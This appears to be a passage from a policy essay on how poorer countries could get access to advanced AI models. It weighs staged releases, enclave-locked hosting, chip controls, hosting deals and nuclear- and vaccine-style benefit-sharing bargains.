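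So if open models trail closed ones by three or four months, a delay protects the bank but does little for the ministry. The ministry would gain more from people who could help it install repairs faster. If it halved the number of its vulnerable computers every two months instead of every six, it would get below 5% in about nine months. It could also disconnect old systems that nobody can repair.

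Tse and colleagues suggest judging a release partly by how well "the receiving society" could withstand misuse. This makes sense for a model that stays in one country, but public weights reach every country at once. A developer following this suggestion would have to wait for the least prepared country to be ready, or at least accept exposing it to attacks.

Delaying release by months is even less useful against biological threats, because a country can't train laboratory staff or build a vaccine factory in that time. For a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus, filtering or permanent restriction makes more sense than a short delay.

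### Why a patent can last 20 years

A drug patent also makes people wait, but its purpose is to fund research, which it does even if nobody uses the delay to prepare. Generic makers know years in advance roughly when the patent will end. The drug is usually as effective then as it was at launch, and patients who first get it 20 years later still benefit.

AI models lose their value much faster. Kimi went from 33% to 81% on Moonshot's hacking test in about three months. A two-year-old model can still translate a leaflet or summarise a patient's record, but few programmers would choose it over a newer one. A delay of several months therefore uses up much of a model's useful life. The developer also can't promise how long the protection will last, because a rival can end it at any time.

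### Staged releases and older models

A developer that delays sharing a model's weights can use the time to learn how people misuse the model, while withdrawing it is still possible. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse before it published the largest. GPT-2 was too weak to do much harm, so the case mainly shows that a staged release is practical.

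In 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai released a much stronger model, GLM-5.3, in stages. Vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings, then other people got broader access, including over the internet. Z.ai published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as a good example, although Z.ai staff helped write their framework. The framework also recommends suspending a release if the model crosses a danger limit at any stage, but it is unclear whether a company would do that after announcing an open model.

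Moonshot left much less time. It offered K3.1 Pro online on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Twelve days is long enough to notice a glaring fault, but too short for any ministry to repair its systems.

Other developers publish models once they are no longer competitive. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year. By then several Chinese open models were better. Releases like this are safe but not very useful, because everyone can already download something as good.

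The weights of an old closed model might still be worth having if the model handled a neglected language unusually well. Releasing them would help more if developers committed in advance to a date, for example 18 months after launch, unless an outside review found a serious danger. A university could then raise money for servers and collect training text while it waited, much as a generic drug maker prepares before a patent expires.

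A country that waits for a delayed release eventually gets a permanent copy and faces less danger from everyone else's copies. Until then, it doesn't have the best model, and it depends on hosted access unless an older open model is good enough. The delay also does little to protect it unless someone helps its institutions install repairs.

### Locking the weights inside the country

A third possibility is to put a closed model in the recipient's country without letting anyone there copy it. Modern chips can prevent copying with a secure enclave, a protected area whose contents are hidden even from the machine's owner.

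A developer that wanted to install its model in a data centre in Nairobi would encrypt the weights before sending them and keep the key. Each time a server started up, a check called remote attestation would take place. The chip would calculate a fingerprint of the software it was running, sign it with a secret code built in by the chip's manufacturer, and send it to the developer. If the fingerprint matched the approved software, the developer would send the key into the enclave, where the chip would unlock the weights. Kenyan officials could ask the model questions, and even fine-tune it if the approved software allowed that, but they couldn't copy the file. A working enclave would therefore prevent diversion, whereas marked medicine packs only help officials recognise drugs that have already been diverted.

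Parts of this are already in ordinary use. Nvidia has built enclaves into its main AI chips since the H100, and Microsoft rents out machines that use them. Apple has used attestation since 2024 to assure iPhone owners that its AI servers keep their data private, although that protects the user's data rather than the weights. In August 2025 Google began selling a version of its closed Gemini models that runs in a customer's own data centre with no internet connection. The first customers included Singapore's government technology agency and Liquid C2, an African cloud company.

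Enclaves work well against hackers who break in over a network and against most dishonest employees, but less well against someone who can open up the server. In October 2025 American researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device costing less than $1,000 recorded the data passing between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers used it to extract the secret keys that Intel and AMD chips use for attestation, and could then make unprotected Nvidia chips look protected. The manufacturers replied that they had not designed their enclaves to resist physical attacks.

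This is a serious problem for hosting abroad, because the host government can always get into the building. A developer could add cameras, sealed cabinets and surprise inspections, which would make an attack harder to hide, but the developer would still have to trust the host country's officials not to send the inspectors home. An enclave also can't stop people from distilling the model through its answers, so the developer would have to limit and check how people use it.

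### Controls built into chips

Researchers have proposed stronger controls that would work on any model, including an open one. One design, FlexHEG, would put a security processor next to each AI chip and enclose both in a case that detects tampering. The processor would let the chip run only work that meets agreed rules. Gomes lists other possibilities, such as chips that work only in approved countries, limits on how much computing a user can do without attestation, and locks that prevent a model from running in more than one place.

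Gomes wants an international body to supervise these controls, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. The idea is attractive, but no country has such a system, and it is hard to see how a chip would distinguish a security officer testing a bank's software from a thief doing the same thing.

The control closest to practical use, checking a chip's location, is much simpler. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed that exported AI chips be able to confirm their location. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could estimate which country a chip was in. Location checks could help catch smugglers, but they don't protect a model's weights.

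Importing countries have reason to be wary of these controls. In July 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied this and publicly opposed building "kill switches" into chips, arguing that hackers could use them too. A hospital whose chips need regular permission from California would be more dependent on the United States than one that rents an ordinary server.

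### National hosting agreements

Several governments and large companies have agreed with American developers to host AI in their own countries. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt data centre complex in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to become the first customer of a new data centre business owned by India's Tata Consultancy Services, starting with 100 megawatts. OpenAI also signed a letter of intent for a large project in Argentina.

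None of these agreements is known to give the host country any rights over OpenAI's weights. Data can stay in the country and answers may arrive a little faster, but the developer still runs the model. The host countries have money, cheap energy or a very large market. Rwanda's government signed an agreement with Anthropic in February 2026, but it covers accounts, training and credits for hosted use, so the computing can remain abroad.

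A country negotiating one of these deals should ask who could turn the model off.

| Arrangement | Who could stop the model |
|---|---|
| Hosted abroad | The developer, its cloud provider or either company's government |
| Hosted locally by the developer | The same companies and governments, plus the host government |
| Locked copy that needs regular new keys | Whoever issues the keys, that organisation's government, or the host government |
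| Locked copy with no connection and no expiry date | The host government; the developer can only withhold updates and repairs |
| Public weights on the country's own servers | Only the country itself |

The fourth arrangement would suit a health ministry very well. Patient records would stay in the country, and the model would have kept working after the US order of June 2026, although a local company that kept serving customers might have broken American law. But a developer has little reason to sell a copy of its best model this way, because it could no longer cut off a customer that started misusing the model.

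One compromise would be to divide the keys. For example, the developer, the host government and three independent organisations in different countries could each hold a part, and any three of the five could renew the model's permission to run. The American government could then not stop the model just by giving orders to the developer, and the host government could not keep it running on its own after a serious abuse. Engineers already know how to split keys this way. Persuading the American government to license the export of the weights on those terms would be harder.

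Even if the weights could be locked perfectly, a poorer country would still have to pay most of the bills for hosting the model, and clinics without internet still couldn't reach the data centre. Local hosting is therefore most useful to a country such as India or Kenya that already has data centres and wants a closed model for sensitive records. A poorer country without data centres or that need would usually do better with a small open model and a model hosted elsewhere.

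## Access in exchange for safety commitments

A developer has little reason to install a locked copy of its best model in a poorer country, and the developer's government has little reason to allow the export. The poorer country might persuade both by offering, for example, inspections of its data centres and help catching people who misuse the model. In return, it would want access that nobody could take away without good cause. Governments have made similar bargains over nuclear technology and flu vaccines, and several researchers want one for AI.

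### What makes a bargain last

If a recipient gets the whole benefit up front, it loses nothing by breaking its promises later. O'Keefe (2024) warns in *Chips for Peace* that a country might leave an agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received. Hosted access avoids this problem because it lasts only as long as the supplier keeps providing it. Chips partly avoid it too. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the best chips go out of date too quickly for a country to usefully stockpile them.

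The supplier also needs a way to check that the recipient is complying, and the recipient needs assurance that the supplier won't cut off access arbitrarily. These two needs are connected. In a hypothetical case, hosted access is worth $10 million a year to a country, and following the rules costs it $2 million a year. The country could secretly let a banned buyer use the model for $15 million, but if the supplier found out, the country would lose five years of access, worth $40 million after compliance costs. Cheating pays only if the chance of getting caught is below 37.5%.

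Suppose there is also a 30% chance each year that the supplier's government will cut off access regardless of whether the country complies. The five years of access are then worth only about $15.5 million on average, and the country gains by cheating unless the chance of getting caught is at least about 97%. A supplier that wants countries to follow its rules therefore has a self-interested reason to provide reliable access.

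A supplier that can never cut off access cannot punish a recipient for breaking its safety commitments. The usual compromise is to list the breaches that justify a cut-off and let someone other than the supplier decide whether one has happened.

### The nuclear bargain

Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, members promise "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses such as electricity and cancer treatment. The five countries that had tested a bomb by 1967 can keep their weapons but promise to negotiate disarmament. Nearly every country joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did.

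The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members aren't making nuclear weapons. Each country declares its nuclear material, and the agency audits the accounts using seals, cameras and visits. It aims to notice quickly if anyone diverts enough for a bomb, which it puts at eight kilograms of plutonium. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material to countries outside these safeguards, so a country that refuses inspectors will struggle to buy fuel.

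This system took a long time to build. Belfield notes that the IAEA agreed its model inspection rules only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after it was founded. Even then its inspectors missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, because they visited only the sites Iraq had declared. A stronger protocol, available since 1997 and accepted by more than 140 countries, lets inspectors visit other places at short notice and test surfaces for traces of uranium. North Korea showed the limits of any such system when it announced its withdrawal in 2003, kept the reactors and skills it had built up as a member, and tested a bomb three years later.

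The IAEA also runs a fuel bank, in case a supplier cuts off a country that has kept its promises. The bank, in Kazakhstan, holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium owned by the agency, about enough to fill one large reactor. Donors gave $150 million to set it up, and the stock was complete by the end of 2019. A country can buy from it at the market price if its normal supply has failed, it can't get fuel elsewhere and it is in good standing with the inspectors. The head of the IAEA decides whether a country qualifies, so the supplier that cut it off has no veto. No country is known to have used the bank yet. Some developing countries feared at first that richer ones would use it as an excuse to stop them enriching their own uranium.

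Developing countries have long complained that they kept their promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, but got too little peaceful nuclear technology in return. The IAEA's budget supports the complaint, since members have to pay for inspections through their dues, while help with peaceful technology depends mostly on voluntary contributions. Africa has only one working nuclear power station, in South Africa. In 2008 the main exporters agreed to sell civilian nuclear technology to India, even though it had tested bombs and never signed the treaty. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) add in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that the treaty created a lasting inequality between countries with and without nuclear weapons.

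The IAEA has still helped many countries set up radiotherapy, and it helped Zanzibar get rid of the tsetse fly by releasing sterilised males. The most important benefit is that a country that gives up nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours do the same. A poorer country could gain from AI safety rules in the same way, even if the promised access is disappointing.

### Flu viruses in exchange for vaccines

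For decades countries sent flu viruses to a WHO laboratory network for free, and companies used them to make vaccines. In early 2007 Indonesia, where bird flu was killing people, stopped sending samples. It had learned that an Australian company had made a vaccine from an Indonesian virus, and it had no assurance that Indonesians would get any. The 2009 swine flu pandemic showed that this worry was reasonable. Rich countries had reserved most of the vaccine in advance, and most of the 78 million donated doses that the WHO sent to 77 countries arrived after the worst was over.

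In 2011 WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under it, countries share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and a vaccine company that wants them signs a contract with the WHO. The company must choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of the vaccine it makes in a pandemic, reserving at least 10% for the WHO at an affordable price, or licensing manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the WHO network that shares the viruses also pay a combined $28 million a year, much of which goes to improving laboratories and surveillance in poorer countries.

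Signing the contracts in advance is a good idea because it avoids having to negotiate with vaccine companies during a pandemic. But no flu pandemic has tested these contracts. A company may also be able to make a vaccine from a virus's published genetic sequence without requesting the sample. A government could also block exports, as India did with COVID-19 vaccines in 2021, regardless of what the manufacturer had signed.

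### The unfinished pandemic annex

WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, partly to extend this bargain to other diseases. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produced. At least half of that share would be a donation. But countries can't sign the agreement until they finish an annex on how to share pathogens and the resulting benefits.

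Countries negotiating the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement missed their deadline in May 2026 and extended it by a year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing proposals, one from a group of African countries and one from the European Union. Both include legally binding contracts, but they differ on who would hold the pathogen samples and genetic data and on when a company's obligations would begin. Countries also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, which would leave the WHO to negotiate the rest with each manufacturer. More than 80 countries had submitted draft contracts by December 2025.

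The talks have moved slowly since. In September, negotiators were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and whether to leave out influenza (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). After another round in November, members repeated their commitment to finish by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). The United States, where several of the largest drug companies are based, left the WHO in January 2026.

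Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that access to samples gives little leverage over companies, because a company can often get the same virus elsewhere and it is hard to prove which sample or sequence a product came from. Love would instead impose the duty to share when a government authorises or buys the product. That seems right for vaccines, because a manufacturer can't avoid the regulators in its main markets. It would work less well for AI, since most countries don't require approval before a developer offers a model, and the governments of developers' most important markets mostly have good access already.

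### What the AI proposals would exchange

A supplier could share the means of building AI, access to finished models, or some of the money AI earns, all of which Dennis and colleagues consider. Money is the most flexible for the recipient and need not spread dangerous capabilities, but rich countries have a poor record of giving it. Only five of 31 donor countries met the UN's foreign aid target in 2023. Chips and model weights give a country the most independence but are the hardest to take back. Hosted access is the easiest to make conditional, but also to withdraw unfairly.

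Under O'Keefe's proposal, each recipient would choose its benefits. Members would regulate their own frontier models and help keep dangerous ones away from non-members. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to the most advanced chips and models.

Under Belfield's main proposal, a country could import large numbers of the best AI chips only if an international agency confirmed that it met the agency's safety standards. Belfield also proposes that the United States, its allies and leading companies train frontier models together. Such a consortium could offer hosted access to poorer countries that accepted its security rules, though these countries would probably be customers with little say in how it was run.

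Other proposals start from the needs of poorer countries. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines a share of AI's economic gains with technology transfer, training and limits on dangerous capabilities. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a public-private partnership, partly modelled on the vaccine fund Gavi and the nuclear fuel bank, to bring advanced AI to places underserved by the market. It acknowledges that misuse risks might limit what the partnership could distribute.

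| Proposal | What a poorer country would get | What it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Dennis and colleagues | Computing and training, access to models, or money | Safety rules for the riskier options |
| O'Keefe | Its choice of subsidised access, help adapting models, reserved computing, training or cash | Regulation of frontier AI, and help in keeping it from non-members |
| Belfield, on chips | The right to import the best chips in bulk | International standards and monitoring |
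| Allied consortium | Hosted access to jointly trained models | The consortium's security rules |
| Adan and colleagues | A share of economic gains, technology and training | Limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities |

The threat to withhold chips would matter to a country planning large data centres, such as Malaysia, but Malawi would care much more about losing hosted access to models. Both threats are weaker because countries could turn to Chinese suppliers instead.

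### What could a poorer country offer?

Very few developing countries could train a frontier model, so their promise not to train a dangerous one is worth little to the United States. By contrast, countries that signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up a real option to build a bomb, and Indonesia had viruses that vaccine companies needed. This difference is probably the biggest weakness of the comparison with nuclear weapons.

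Poorer countries have other things to offer. A government can prosecute people who sell stolen accounts, give investigators quick access to evidence, and stop smugglers from sending chips through its ports. It can also let outsiders inspect the data centres that hold a model. This help is worth most in countries with many chips or users, so Malaysia and Nigeria have more to bargain with than Burundi.

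A country might also try to bargain with data, as Indonesia did with its viruses. Uganda could, for example, refuse to share recordings of its languages with a developer that offered nothing in return. But Love's objection applies here too, because the developer could pay Ugandans directly to record themselves.

The clearest bargains so far involve rich countries. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42, which had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems and follow security rules that both governments supported. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. So suppliers will trade access for safeguards when the buyer has money and cheap energy, but nobody has yet offered similar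 terms to Zambia, a much poorer country.

### A duty that rich countries already have

Article 66.2 of TRIPS already requires developed countries to give their companies and institutions incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries, so that those countries can build "a sound and viable technological base". The least developed countries don't have to promise anything further in return. Uganda, Zambia and Rwanda qualify, but Kenya, Ghana and India don't.

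Rich countries have done little to fulfil this duty. They have had to report on their efforts every year since 2003. Suerie Moon examined 292 programmes that they reported between 1999 and 2007, and found that only about 22% involved technology transfer to the WTO's least developed members. Many of the others were ordinary aid projects or helped countries outside that group.

The article sets no minimum size for the incentives and doesn't oblige any company to transfer anything. A government could apply it to AI by giving a tax credit to a developer that trained engineers in Kampala, or by paying for local computing. Cheap export loans might also count, but they would have to be much larger than they have been. Dennis and colleagues report that the US Export-Import Bank approved nearly $8 million to help countries buy American AI technology between January 2020 and September 2023, which would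 buy a few hundred top chips for the whole world.

### What governments agreed in 2026

India hosted an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Before the summit, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) proposed a public infrastructure programme that would use Indian supercomputers to provide partner countries with computing credits and training. It also recommended that the summit's final declaration commit signatories to open-weight models.

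Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration, which refers to a charter on spreading access to AI. The charter is voluntary and does not specify an amount of funding or computing power. At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build basic AI capacity.

Companies and charities made the clearer financial promises. Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion in AI in developing countries by 2030, though much of this is ordinary business investment that will go where customers can pay. A month before the summit, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI promised $50 million in money, technology and support, or about $50,000 a clinic, to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. Neither promise depends on the host country accepting new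 safety rules.

India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on chip and mineral supplies. This looks more like a bargain, since India aligned itself with American technology policy and could hope for better access in return. But membership didn't protect India's access to Mythos in June.

In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was scheduled to meet first in Geneva in July 2026. Under the resolution, the meeting would end with a summary by its co-chairs, which would not commit anyone to provide anything. The United States, the most important supplier of AI models, has shown little enthusiasm for the process and voted against appointing the panel's members.

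China has offered cooperation with fewer conditions. In 2024 it promised to hold ten training workshops, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025, and it leads a UN group on AI skills with Zambia. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The workshop promise is concrete but small. The proposal set no budget and guaranteed no computing power, so a health ministry could not have planned around it.

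### Would countries get AI anyway?

Dennis and colleagues consider the objection that these bargains may be redundant because AI is spreading quickly without them. This is largely right for ordinary uses, since a government has little reason to accept foreign inspections in return for a chatbot its citizens can already use.

But some benefits aren't available on the market. No open model can yet fully replace the restricted ones that find flaws in banking software, and a country can't buy a guarantee that its hosted access will survive a change in US policy. Benefits like these are worth bargaining for, and a country can rely on ordinary competition for the rest.

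### When an offer becomes a threat

Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful country could restrict a technology that would have spread on its own, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. The abandoned AI Diffusion Framework came close to this, because a government could double its new limit on chips by aligning its security and export rules with American ones.

An offer of access is arguably coercive if a country that refuses it ends up worse off than if nobody had made it. The conditions should also relate to the danger the model poses. A supplier can reasonably ask a bank to protect its logins before using a model that is good at hacking, but not ask the bank's government to change its vote at the UN or buy chips from only one country.

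Poorer countries would be harder to bully if they negotiated together. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) suggests that India could use its large market to demand terms that also help others. India might do so, but in 2026 it bargained mainly for its own institutions, as most governments would. A regional group that bought hosted access jointly, as the Pan American Health Organization buys medicines, would have a more direct interest in good terms for its smaller members.

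Developing countries would also need to take part in the talks. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN count showing that every G7 country took part in all seven of the international AI initiatives it examined outside the UN, while 118 countries took part in none. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) recommends paying for developing countries to join global talks. This would cost very little, and a ministry with two AI specialists can't otherwise send one to Geneva for two weeks.

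### Holding the supplier to its word

Perhaps the most serious objection is that nobody can enforce such a bargain against the country that supplies the model. The developer can close the accounts of a recipient that cheats, but the recipient has almost no remedy if the supplier's government breaks its word. Even a treaty commitment would probably not have restored Zambia's access in June 2026, since treaties usually have a security exception, as TRIPS does.

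The nuclear fuel bank suggests that a reserve set up in advance, outside the supplier's control, protects countries better than a promise. For AI, this could be a data centre in a neutral country, run by an international body, with a tested model ready for members that had lost their usual service through no fault of their own. If 20 ministries each used a billion tokens a month at $1 per million, the computing would cost $240,000 a year. Keeping enough idle chips for all of them to switch at once would cost more, but still far less than the $150 million that donors gave for the fuel bank's uranium.

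The reserve would have to start with an open-weight model, because the American government could cut off a closed American model even if it were in the reserve. An open-weight model would keep a clinic's software running during a dispute, but it couldn't replace a restricted security model.
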